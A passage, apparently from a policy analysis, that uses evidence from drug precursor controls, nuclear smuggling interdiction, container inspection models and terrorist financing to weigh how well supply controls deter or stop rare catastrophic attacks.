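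The best-known example is the US clampdown on ephedrine in mid-1995, which tripled the price of methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, followed the market and its users before, during and after the disruption. Purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, treatment admissions fell by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

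The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had almost recovered within eighteen. The New Republic attributed the recovery to the many ways suppliers could find new manufacturing processes.

Because the study relies mainly on changes over time, something else that happened in 1995 could explain part of the result. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, had already checked an earlier study of the same clampdown against other data. They found no 1995 price rise in the government's published series. But emergency-room visits involving methamphetamine fell by 31 per cent nationally, and the share of male arrestees in San Diego who tested positive fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. The disruption was probably real, but the size of the price rise is less certain.

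Reuter and Caulkins add that the benefit of such a control depends on its total effect over time rather than its peak. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the total reduction would equal four and a half months of normal admissions. The control's burdens, such as paperwork for legitimate companies, may continue long after that.

Later laws closed many laboratories without reducing drug use. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain the two chemicals. Shops had to limit purchases and keep the medicines out of customers' reach, and most states also made buyers show identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare those that already had a law with those that did not.

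They estimate that the laws cut the number of laboratories the police discovered by 36 per cent and production capacity within a state by about a quarter. But the price did not rise, purity did not fall, and the share of workers and hospital patients who tested positive did not drop. Users were probably getting methamphetamine from elsewhere. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that domestic laboratories, excluding the largest, supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used in 2004, and imports from Mexico grew at about the time the laws came in.

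The 1995 clampdown appears to have cut off much of the market's supply at once, whereas the state laws mainly affected small producers who bought from shops. Reducing the number of laboratories was still useful, because they pollute and can catch fire. But anyone who judged the laws by the number of laboratories closed would badly overestimate their effect on drug use.

Other studies of ingredient controls have found conflicting results. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviewed twelve studies that linked these controls to lower purity and fewer hospital admissions, but the same research team led all twelve. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear improvement in public health in the Czech Republic, where small producers dominated. Organised crime also became more involved there, and controls are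 less useful if professionals replace the amateurs they drive out.

In the long run, American methamphetamine became cheaper and purer despite the controls. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019) reports that the price per pure gram fell from $68 to $56 between 2013 and 2017. Samples from late 2018 averaged 97.5 per cent pure, which was purer than before the 1995 clampdown.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths

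The largest effect of an ingredient control may be much more recent. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in the United States over fifteen years. They then fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to congressional testimony by Liu (2026). *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) suggests that a major disruption to the fentanyl trade caused a sharp drop in deaths, and that Chinese government action may have caused the disruption. Reuter, Caulkins and Pollack, who had all doubted the value of tougher enforcement, co-wrote the paper.

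The paper relies on several kinds of indirect evidence. Seizures fell at about the same time as deaths, as did the purity of the fentanyl that the DEA tested. Inter-American Dialogue (2026) reports that Reddit posts complaining of shortages rose in July 2023, peaked later that year and stayed high in 2024. Deaths also began falling at about the same time in Canada, where drug policy is very different but traffickers also get their ingredients from China.

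China's role is harder to establish. After China restricted fentanyl itself, Mexican groups began making the drug with ingredients from Chinese companies. In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments agreed to act against those suppliers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026), Chinese authorities then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict roughly 55 more substances. But US deaths had started to fall months before the agreement.

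Humphreys, one of the paper's authors, thinks China may have started its crackdown earlier. A former US official writing for Carnegie India (2026) describes months of quiet diplomacy before the November meeting, which makes an earlier crackdown possible but doesn't show that China acted. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution is sceptical because relations were tense at the time and Beijing would have wanted to publicise any help it gave. Reuter defended the paper modestly, saying "we thought we could make a case" (Fortune (2026)). A summary from CISSM, a research centre at Reuter's university, makes a stronger claim than the paper, calling a supply disruption the likely cause.

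Critics also question whether a shortage explains the fall in deaths. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that weaker fentanyl does not necessarily mean less is on sale, and that Reddit users are not typical of people who take the drug. The epidemiologist Nabarun Dasgupta notes that deaths fell earlier in some parts of the country than in others, and he thinks users have protected themselves, for example by taking less fentanyl or no longer taking it alone. The Cato Institute's *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* raises the possibility that so many people died during the pandemic that fewer remained at risk.

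Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, compare these explanations. They conclude that wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and looser rules on prescribing buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, had too little effect to explain a fall of about half in fentanyl deaths. They also find little support for the idea that deaths fell because fewer people were left at risk. Deaths from stimulants alone stayed stable, which suggests a cause specific to fentanyl.

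That cause might not be a shortage. Dealers have been mixing in xylazine, an animal sedative that can cause severe wounds, and some users say it has made them more careful. Midgette and Reuter still call the decline "largely a puzzle". A shortage probably contributed, but nobody has shown how much of the decline it caused or how much of the shortage China caused.

US overdose deaths have not rebounded the way methamphetamine use did after 1995. Deaths from all drugs peaked at 112,418 a year in August 2023 and fell to 66,937 in the year to April 2026 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). In the year to March 2026 they still fell by 12 per cent, although they rose in 430 counties (Jennings 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

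Fentanyl supply in the West shows signs of recovering. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, tracked fentanyl in urine samples from people in treatment for drug use. In the West, the average concentration fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. It then more than tripled, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was about 50 per cent above its early 2023 level. In the other regions, the average fell by between 34 and 65 per cent over the whole period.

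Powder, which is usually stronger than counterfeit pills, has been replacing them in the West, so the rise there may reflect a change of product rather than the end of a shortage. But when the national decline slowed, Reuter and colleagues suggested that producers might have found other sources of ingredients.

Price data would help settle the matter, but the DEA stopped giving outside researchers detailed figures on price and purity in 2017. The lack of data also makes it hard to judge the US missile strikes on suspected drug boats, which began in 2025. The strikes cannot have started the fall in deaths, which began two years earlier. In the risks-and-prices model, the strikes would make crews demand more money, but traffickers could still replace the lost drugs cheaply.

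### Which lessons apply to rare attacks

Drug enforcement suggests that a control meant to prevent a rare attack should restrict something the attacker needs, can't easily make, and can get from only a few suppliers. The material for a nuclear bomb fits that description, and synthetic DNA may too. The control also has to cover nearly all the suppliers. If it misses a large one, it may achieve as little as the restrictions on cold medicines did.

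Attackers might take longer than drug producers to recover from such a control. The methamphetamine market recovered within eighteen months because many people could make money by finding a way around the shortage, and users benefited no matter who found it. A small group planning an attack would often have to solve the problem alone. But if the group needs something that criminals already sell, it can wait for the market to recover.

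How long a control lasts can matter more than how well it works at first. In the earlier example, a lasting control that stopped 60 per cent of attempts cut the ten-year risk from 18.1 to 7.7 per cent. A control that stopped every attempt for eighteen months and then failed completely would cut it only to 15.6 per cent, even if none of the blocked groups tried again.

Methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by more than half in 1995, but a fall in drug use doesn't measure the share of plots that a control would intercept. A control that halves a market may stop almost no plots if the plotters pay the higher price.

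The finding that tougher enforcement adds little may not apply to rare attacks either, because it comes mostly from drugs with millions of regular buyers. Most materials for a catastrophic attack have no mass market. They are more like a new drug whose buyers and sellers can't yet find each other. Caulkins, Pollack and Reuter think enforcement may work best at that stage, though it is also the stage for which they have the least evidence.

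Drug dealers can pass the cost of enforcement on to their customers, but a group planning an attack has no customers and must bear the cost itself. It may still depend on people who work for money, such as smugglers, thieves and corrupt officials. The risks-and-prices model applies to them, and the American record suggests that a higher risk of prison won't deter them all, since dealers kept selling cocaine at falling prices while that risk rose fivefold. But a group that needs help from someone inside a nuclear facility may have only one person to ask, whereas a drug gang can usually replace a dealer it loses.

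## What nuclear and arms smuggling show about interception and deterrence

Even a modest interception rate could greatly hinder groups that have only one load, but that rate is much harder to estimate for nuclear material than for drugs. Customs officers seize cocaine every day but see so few nuclear cases that researchers have to rely mostly on models. It is even harder to know how many groups never try because they expect to fail.

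### Seizures without a denominator

The main public record of nuclear smuggling is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), the database received reports of 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, so it is not evidence of more smuggling. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The other 111 may have had no incidents, failed to detect them or chosen not to report them.

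The database can't be used to calculate an interception rate, because it doesn't include attempts that nobody noticed. Suppose the authorities foiled all three of the 2024 incidents that the IAEA linked to probable trafficking or malicious use. They would have stopped 75 per cent of attempts if one other got through, but only 5 per cent if 57 others did.

Trends in seizures are just as ambiguous. According to Physics Today, most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon have involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. Large loads may have stopped turning up because security at nuclear sites improved, or because smugglers are good enough not to get caught. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales of nuclear or other radioactive material have succeeded.

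Bunn noticed the same problem in older data. By 2005 the IAEA had documented eighteen confirmed seizures of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. None of the known cases seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. That is reassuring only if the thieves who get caught are typical, and competent thieves who already have buyers may be less likely to get caught.

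The total number of thefts is easier to estimate, because owners often notice when something is missing. States have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993, about 400 of them during transport. The material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But most stolen or missing material comes from industrial and medical devices, which thieves may take for their scrap value, so the recovery rate is a poor guide to the chance of recovering bomb material after a planned theft.

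Random checks can fill the gap for common offences. *Nuclear Terrorism* (US National Academies, 2024) describes an exercise in which the National Cargo Bureau, a ship-safety organisation, opened 500 containers of a kind that inspectors usually leave alone and found that 55 per cent broke safety rules. Random checks can't work for something that might be in one container in two billion. Governments also send testers through checkpoints with hidden material, but they don't publish the results, and a test measures only how well the system catches the testers.

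### Inspecting shipping containers

Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006) had no measured rate, so they modelled US port security in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*. Their model has eleven layers of security, including checks on shippers, software that flags suspicious containers, radiation monitors, imaging machines and inspection by hand. The government first chooses an inspection strategy, and the terrorists then choose the response that gives them the best chance of getting through. For each budget, the model finds the strategy that works best against that response without delaying trade too long.

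Wein and colleagues estimated that the system of the time had about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a weapon whose smugglers had prepared for inspection. Its main weakness was that only the 2 to 3 per cent of containers flagged as suspicious were tested further. Better equipment for testing those containers would not have detected a bomb in any other container.

The 10 per cent estimate is an informed guess about a system with obvious gaps. It comes almost entirely from two early checks, each of which the paper assumes has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 per cent. Wein and colleagues say they chose such inputs "somewhat arbitrarily", while trying to err on the high side.

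Raising detection to at least 90 per cent would have cost about $2 billion a year at US ports or $11 billion a year at foreign ones. Most of the money would pay staff, especially the teams who open containers. Foreign inspection costs more because there are more ports to cover and many operate longer hours. Wein and colleagues still preferred foreign inspection because a bomb that inspectors find in an American port has already reached a possible target.

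Even $11 billion could be worth paying if the threat is large enough. Bunn put the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at $4 trillion. At that cost, raising detection at US ports from 10 to 90 per cent would pay for itself if, without inspection, one bomb smuggled in by container would explode every 1,600 years. Inspection abroad would pay for itself if the rate were one every 290 years. Both figures assume that tighter inspection doesn't lead a group to choose another route, and that finding the bomb prevents the damage.

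The model also assumes that staff recognise what a good scan shows, which they don't always do. When ABC News shipped depleted uranium to the United States as a test, the analyst missed it, although the object was clearly visible when the scan was reviewed later.

In 2007 Congress required scans of all US-bound containers before they leave foreign ports. The National Academies report that successive secretaries of homeland security have waived the requirement every two years since. Customs officers typically inspect about 3 per cent of containers on arrival, and they and their foreign partners scan less than 1 per cent at foreign ports. The Academies expect that inspecting every container would cause delays like those during the pandemic, but that an attack would bring enormous pressure to do it anyway.

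Radiation monitoring has spread much further than scanning or inspection by hand. Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, counts about 4,000 radiation monitors at more than 500 border crossings under a US programme with over 60 partner countries. The 10 per cent estimate is probably out of date as a result, but no public figure has replaced it. Few studies have even looked at how these programmes work from day to day, according to *Combating nuclear smuggling?*

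### How much inspection would deter an attacker

A container inspection that would probably miss a bomb might still deter a group from sending one. Wein and colleagues thought a 20 to 40 per cent chance of detection might be enough, and recommended random inspections of 20 to 40 per cent of the containers that the software classed as trusted. They did not derive the 20 to 40 per cent range from a model of what terrorists want.

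Bier and Haphuriwat (2011), in *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect*, looked for the number of inspections that would leave the defender with the smallest expected loss. Haphuriwat and colleagues (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, then studied how inspection works together with the threat of retaliation. Their model treats the attacker as someone who compares an expected gain with an expected cost. For a single bomb, it needs five quantities:

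- q is the chance that inspectors find the bomb, which equals the share of containers they inspect multiplied by the chance that an inspection finds a bomb.
- V is the value of a successful attack to the attacker.
- C is the cost of getting the weapon and smuggling it.
- S is the harm that retaliation does to the attacker after a successful attack.
- F is the harm that retaliation does to the attacker after a failed one.

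The attacker goes ahead if

(1 − q) × (V − S) > q × F + C

The left side is the expected gain from success, after retaliation. The right side is the expected punishment for failure plus the cost of the plot. Solving for q gives the detection chance at which the attacker gives up:

q = 1 − (C + F) / (V − S + F)

Haphuriwat and colleagues set V at $3 trillion, the same as the damage to the United States. They put the cost of the plot at between $500 million and $1 billion, the harm from retaliation after a success at $2.98 trillion, and the harm after a failure at either zero or $50 billion. With a plot that costs $1 billion, the formula gives these results:

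| When the defender retaliates | Detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Never | 99.97% |
| Only after a failed attempt | 98.3% |
| Only after a successful attack | 95% |
| After either | 27% |

Haphuriwat and colleagues concluded that, without heavy retaliation, the defender would probably have to inspect every container. If inspections find 80 per cent of bombs, even inspecting every container would deter the attacker only in the last case, where inspecting about a third would be enough.

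The 27 per cent figure, however, is very sensitive to the gap between two guesses, the $3 trillion value of success and the $2.98 trillion harm from retaliation. If retaliation did $2.9 trillion of harm instead, the required chance of detection would rise to 66 per cent. The conclusion that deterrence without retaliation requires near-perfect detection depends much less on the exact numbers, because it holds whenever success is worth far more to the attacker than the plot costs.

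The attacker also has to believe the threat of retaliation. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) adds a third stage in which the defender decides whether to retaliate. The defender does so only if retaliating would hurt it less than backing down, which would damage its reputation and forgo public approval. An attacker who expects the defender to back down ignores the threat, so the defender has to rely on inspection alone. In the paper's main example, the defender has to inspect every container if retaliation after a successful attack isn't credible.

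The United States can threaten retaliation with some credibility, having sent forces into Afghanistan about four weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But the drop in the requirement from 95 to 27 per cent comes from adding a further $50 billion punishment for a plot that failed. A government may find it hard to justify retaliation on that scale when nobody has died. It also needs someone to punish, and a small group that stole its material has much less to lose than a state that supplied the bomb. Bunn thinks a deliberate handover is very unlikely because a state would be risking its territory and government.

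### Screening that pays only if it deters

Merrick and McLay (2010), in *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?*, considered a less destructive threat, the dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. They assumed a 10 per cent chance of one smuggling attempt in ten years, during which 204 million containers would arrive. They also assumed that half of the loads that got through would lead to an attack, at a cost of $40 billion. Without screening, the expected loss is about $10 per container.

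Screening would cost $6 per container. With so many false alarms, opening a container after an alarm would cost more than it saved, so on these figures customs officers should ignore the alarms. Screening would then catch nothing and raise the expected cost from $10 to $16. It would be worthwhile only if dropping it would raise the number of attempts by 60 per cent or more.

This is useful because nobody can say exactly how many smugglers the monitors deter, but an official may be able to judge whether attempts would rise by more or less than 60 per cent. But the deterrence would last only until smugglers learned that nobody opened the containers.

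A nuclear bomb changes the calculation because it does so much more damage. If an attack costs $3 trillion and Merrick and McLay's other costs stay the same, following up alarms becomes worthwhile, and screening costs about $21 per container, including those inspections. Even if screening and inspection stopped only one bomb in ten and deterred no one, they would pay for themselves as long as the chance of a smuggling attempt was above about 3 per cent per decade.

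Data on real smugglers provide a limited check on all these models. Thompson found 64 cases of radioactive or nuclear material crossing a border, 56 of them with enough detail to analyse. The smugglers mostly wanted money, and hoped for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, often in places where people earned less than $5,000 a year. Thompson counted a prison sentence as lost income, which made the gain from success about two to five times the loss from arrest.

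A smuggler who weighed gains and losses equally would keep going until the chance of arrest reached somewhere between 67 and 83 per cent. But people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Allowing for that, Thompson tentatively concluded that deterrence begins when smugglers think they have about a 40 per cent chance of being arrested and is complete at about 70 per cent.

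The cases barely test this conclusion. The smugglers might have knowingly accepted a high chance of arrest in only nine of them, and those nine have other possible explanations, such as corrupt officials. Thompson also mentions a 2016 US Government Accountability Office report that scanners deterred at least one crossing. Even if the range is right for people selling stolen material, a group that wants to use a bomb has different gains and losses.

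### Levi's case for imperfect defences

Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* is more optimistic about partial defences. Levi argues that a plot has to succeed at every stage, and that planners who fear failure may give up long before any layer of defence is perfect. Times Higher Education's *Fear the attacker but don't panic* describes Levi's typical nuclear terrorist as "failure-averse, resource-limited" and as likely as anyone else to make mistakes. Levi's "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", according to Potter's review for the Arms Control Association, is that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong.

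Groups with education or money have made such mistakes. In June 2007 a group that included highly educated men built two car bombs in London, then left one of them where parking was illegal. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with contacts among Russian weapons scientists, kept its circle of experts small to protect secrecy, and its anthrax attack failed.

Levi reaches a different conclusion from Haphuriwat and colleagues partly because they make different assumptions about what a group loses when its plot fails. In the model, the group loses the money it spent on the plot and suffers any retaliation. The planners Levi describes also care about wasted years, lost members and humiliation. F in the inequality can include those losses, even if nobody retaliates.

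Suppose there is no retaliation and the plot's price is small compared with what is at stake. A group that minds failure a quarter as much as it values success gives up when the chance of detection reaches 80 per cent. If it minds failure as much as it values success, it gives up at 50 per cent. To be deterred by a chance in the 20 to 40 per cent range that Wein and colleagues suggested, a group has to mind failure between one and a half and four times as much as it values success. Some organisations may feel that way about their only bomb, but it is a strong assumption about a group that wants to destroy a city.

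Levi's argument holds even when the fear of failure is less extreme, because the port is only one of several places where a plot can fail. A group that minds failure a quarter as much as it values success will go ahead only if its overall chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the other stages already leave it a 25 per cent chance, a port inspection that detects one bomb in five lowers that to 20 per cent, and the group has no reason to start. The same inspection would not deter a group that was confident about everything except the port.

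Levi adds that defences can strengthen one another. A group that gives up on robbing a well-guarded site may turn to the black market, where the seller could be an undercover police officer. Guards who can't stop a theft may still notice it, so that border officials know to look for the material. Multiplying the defences' separate failure rates would understate their combined value in such cases, but could overstate it if they share weaknesses.

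However, Bunn notes that both Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to buy nuclear weapons or material, and these were two of the groups that came closest to Levi's description. The difficulty did not stop them from starting, though they may have given up sooner than they would have if the search had been easier. Deterrence also depends on how likely a group thinks it is to fail, and a confident planner may misjudge the real chance.

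### Guarding the source or the border

In Bunn's model, better security at nuclear sites reduces the risk of nuclear terrorism mostly by stopping plots and only a little by deterring them. The model put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack at 29 per cent over ten years. Bunn considered a security programme that halves the success rate of thefts, makes a black-market purchase 40 per cent less likely to succeed, and leads some groups to give up, so that attempts fall by 20 per cent. The ten-year risk then drops to 14 per cent. Without the fall in attempts, it would be 17 per cent.

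Border controls that stopped one bomb in ten, whatever their destination, would cut the same risk only from 29 to 27 per cent. They would have to stop more than half to match the better site security. Bunn doubts that border detection could do so well. Governments know where their nuclear material is until someone steals it, and after that it could be anywhere. Bunn compares relying on the border to a football team defending its own goal line when that line is thousands of kilometres long.

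But Bunn's site-security figures are assumptions too. Groups might respond to better guards by recruiting more people or buying better weapons, in which case a modest improvement would achieve less. Guards also can't help with material that has already gone missing, so Bunn supports some border detection, while expecting less from it than from site security.

Bunn and Levi agree that no single defence will be perfect, and differ mainly over how much to expect from the later ones. On Bunn's numbers, a cheap, leaky border control may be worth having alongside better guards. Even if the chance of an attack were only 1 per cent over ten years, the expected loss would be about $4 billion a year, so a measure that cut that loss by a tenth would be worth up to $400 million a year.

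### Two arms pipelines

Some seizures stop much more than one load, which an interception rate doesn't measure. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. The owner diverted the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed thousands of parts. They came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had also supplied Iran and North Korea. That December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

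The seizure deserves only part of the credit. Intelligence agencies had already penetrated the network, and Libya had been in secret talks with Britain and the United States since March 2003. The search also missed one container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. This hardly mattered, because the Libyan government had by then changed its policy and reported the delivery.

Seizures of weapons bound for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, have had no such effect. The United States and its partners stopped about twenty Iranian smuggling vessels between 2015 and 2024, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In July 2025, US Central Command announced that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had seized more than 750 tons of munitions and equipment, including hundreds of missiles. Earlier that month, the Houthis had sunk two cargo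 ships in the Red Sea.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what share of the supply those 750 tons represented. The seizures kept some missiles out of use that the Houthis might have used to sink more ships. But Iran made the weapons itself and could replace them, much as cocaine traffickers replace lost loads. Exposing the trade didn't end it either, since Iran's role was already widely known.

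Khan's network was easier to break because it depended on secrecy and on a few people with rare skills. Suppose a network plans ten shipments and each has a 10 per cent chance of interception. If a seizure stops only that shipment, nine arrive on average. If the first seizure exposes the network and ends it, only about 5.9 arrive. The same interception rate then prevents 41 per cent of deliveries instead of 10 per cent.

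This advantage is largest when a weapon takes many deliveries, as Libya's enrichment plant did. A group moving a complete bomb in one load faces a 10 per cent chance of interception only once. Catching that group might expose its suppliers and prevent a later plot, but if the bomb gets through, stopping later plots would not make up for it.

### What a quarter-century without an attack proves

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty-five years since September 2001. This could mean that the controls work, or that the threat was never large enough to need them. The absence of an attack rules out some very high estimates of the risk, but far fewer than one might expect.

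If the annual risk of an attack is constant, the chance of no attack in 25 years is exp(−25 × annual risk). The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the annual risk that makes this chance 5 per cent. That requires 25 × annual risk to equal about 3, so the bound is 3 ÷ 25, or about 12 per cent a year. Twenty-five years without an attack is therefore only just enough evidence to reject an annual risk as alarmingly high as 12 per cent.

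The record is therefore almost useless for telling whether a control halved a small risk. The chance of 25 years without an attack is 61 per cent if the annual risk is 2 per cent, and 78 per cent if it is 1 per cent. After 25 such years, someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should raise the probability of the lower one only from 50 to 56 per cent. It would take about 300 years without an attack for the evidence to favour 1 per cent over 2 per cent by twenty to one.

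The absence of an attack so far is consistent with Bunn's estimate. If the risk was 29 per cent per decade, the chance of no attack in the twenty years after Bunn published the estimate was about 50 per cent. In 2006 other informed observers put the ten-year risk anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. The chance of two decades without an attack was 98 per cent under the lowest estimate and 25 per cent under the highest. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lowest estimate over the highest by about four to one, which should shift opinion towards the lower estimates but is not conclusive.

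Earlier stages of a plot happen more often than attacks, so we can learn more from them, but they are also rare. Bunn knew of three to six attempts to get a weapon or material, and none led to an attack. If six independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on each attempt's chance of success is still 39 per cent. With three attempts, it is 63 per cent.

Years without an attack also can't show whether controls are stopping attacks or deterring them, or whether nobody capable is trying, because the record would look the same in each case. A government that wants to know whether its port inspections detect smuggling will learn more from a few hundred covert tests than from waiting another decade to see if an attack happens. To find out whether the inspections deter anyone, it needs captured plans, informants or testimony from people who abandoned a plot.

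## What terrorist financing shows about cutting off money

Every attack costs money, so governments also try to prevent terrorism by controlling payments. These controls help only if the plotters can't replace the money or if the payments lead the police to them.

### How the controls work

The main international rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering. *Mission Accomplished* (Ferencsik, 2018) describes how the United States pressed FATF to take on terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. FATF rates how well each country follows its recommendations and blacklists countries that won't cooperate, which makes it more expensive for others to do business with them.

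Governments have four main tools. An asset freeze makes banks block the accounts of people and organisations on an official list. Customer checks require banks to find out who is opening an account or sending a transfer. Banks must report payments that look suspicious to a government office called a financial intelligence unit. Investigators can search bank records to learn whom a suspect has paid and who has paid the suspect.

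Freezes and record searches work only once the government has a suspect's name. Customer checks and suspicious-payment reports could in principle expose unknown plotters, but banks have little information that would help identify them. *Monograph on Terrorist Financing* (Roth, Greenburg and Wille, 2004), a staff study for the US commission on the 2001 attacks, found that about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. The transfers were so ordinary that the controls of the time could not have flagged them. Financial companies later tried and failed to build profiles of terrorist cells.

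This is harder still because plots are rare. Suppose a bank handles ten million payments a year, ten of them for a plot. Software that flags nine of those ten, and only one in a thousand of the rest, would raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the police already have a suspect's name, the bank can look up the account. Roth and colleagues concluded that banks help most by keeping accurate customer records for investigators to use.

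### Starving a group or finding a plot

Governments use these tools either to starve a group of money or to find a plot by following its payments.

Al-Qaeda's finances before 2001 show how hard it is to prevent attacks by cutting off a group's money. Roth and colleagues put its budget at about $30 million a year, of which some $20 million went to the Taliban, who sheltered it in Afghanistan. The September 2001 plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, less than 2 per cent of one year's budget. If controls had cut al-Qaeda's income by 90 per cent, the remaining $3 million could still have paid for six such plots. The hijackers didn't need all their money, and sent back about $26,000 in the days before the attack.

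A poorer al-Qaeda might still have been less dangerous. The figure for the plot's cost excludes the camps where al-Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers, because the camps existed independently of the plot, according to an appendix to the 9/11 Commission's staff monograph. Deep cuts to al-Qaeda's budget might have closed some camps or ended the Taliban's protection of the group, leaving it with fewer capable people.

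Roth and colleagues thought that cutting off all of al-Qaeda's money was practically impossible, but that tracking it had been a very effective way to locate operatives and disrupt plots. They had access to secret files, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they didn't say what share of plots investigators found this way. Financial records are also useful after an attack. *Private Actors in the Fight Against Terrorist Financing* (2012) argues that they are more reliable than other intelligence for reconstructing what happened and how the group works. That knowledge may help to prevent the group's next attack.

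Cutting off a group's money can make its plots harder to find, because freezing an account warns the owner and ends the trail of payments. Leaving the account open to watch the payments is risky too. Before 2001, FBI agents learned a good deal about suspected fund-raisers in the United States but had no plan for stopping them. By 2004, al-Qaeda was moving money through couriers and informal networks, which gave investigators much less to follow.

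### What attacks cost

Most known attacks cost far less than those of September 2001. The estimates below for the other attacks are UN figures cited in Limodio's *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks* (2022), except the one for London, which comes from IEMed's *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018).

| Attack | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| US embassies in East Africa, 1998 | $50,000 or less |
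| USS Cole, Aden, 2000 | $10,000 or less |
| United States, September 2001 | $400,000–500,000 |
| Bali, 2002 | $50,000 or less |
| Marriott Hotel, Jakarta, 2003 | About $30,000 |
| Istanbul, 2003 | Less than $40,000 |
| Madrid, 2004 | About $10,000 |
| London, 2005 | About $14,000 |

*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and press reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. More than half the cells drew at least partly on their members' wages, welfare payments or savings, and only about a quarter had support from an international terrorist organisation. Islamic charities helped fund just two of the cells. The sample covers only the best-documented plots, so it may leave out many that never got far enough to cost much.

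If controls had made it impossible to raise more than $10,000 without getting caught, three-quarters of these plots could still have gone ahead unchanged. The limit might still be very valuable if the remaining quarter included every plot capable of killing thousands, but worthless against catastrophe if such plots could also be carried out for $10,000 or less.

In Oftedal's data, 10 of the 19 cells that paid for everything themselves carried out their attacks, compared with 4 of the 19 that had outside support. Payments from known terrorists may have exposed the cells that received them to investigators. But the self-financed cells were also smaller and had simpler plans, which could also explain why more of them succeeded. Even if funding made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

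Self-financed cells became more common. They made up none of the cells in the sample up to 2001, 44 per cent from 2002 to 2007, and 61 per cent from 2008 to 2013. Oftedal thinks tighter financial controls are a likely reason. Brzoska (2011), in *Counter-Terrorist Financing*, concludes that the controls helped to reduce transnational terrorism but probably shifted some of it to home-grown attacks.

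### Whether weapons of mass killing are expensive

A lack of money has limited some of terrorists' more ambitious plans. Jemaah Islamiyah, a South-East Asian militant group, dropped plans for a chemical factory and for larger attacks in Manila because it lacked funds, according to Oftedal's account of papers from one of its hideouts that came to light in 2006. The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 could not afford the more powerful bomb they wanted. Neither case shows that financial controls caused the shortage, and the first does not show that the factory would have produced a working weapon.

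The cost of a nuclear plot is extremely uncertain. Haphuriwat and colleagues assumed between $500 million and $1 billion in their model of container inspection. Even the lower figure is about seventeen times al-Qaeda's annual budget before 2001. The smugglers in Thompson's study, by contrast, hoped for tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, which al-Qaeda could easily have paid. But few smuggling cases involve enough material for a bomb, and a buyer would still need engineers, equipment and somewhere to work.

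Money doesn't guarantee success. Aum Shinrikyo was rich, but its anthrax attack failed. If a group mainly lacks skill, taking away part of its money may not change its chances much, unless it was going to use that money to hire experts.

A large weapons programme would also give investigators more payments to find. If each payment had a one in a thousand chance of attracting attention, independently of the others, a plot with 20 payments would have a 2 per cent chance of exposure and a programme with 2,000 payments would have an 86 per cent chance. But a convincing front company could make all the payments look normal, so the real chance could be much lower. Financial controls probably work better against a big programme than against a bombing, but they would have little to detect if a few skilled people could build a weapon cheaply.

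### Neumann's criticism and Levitt's reply

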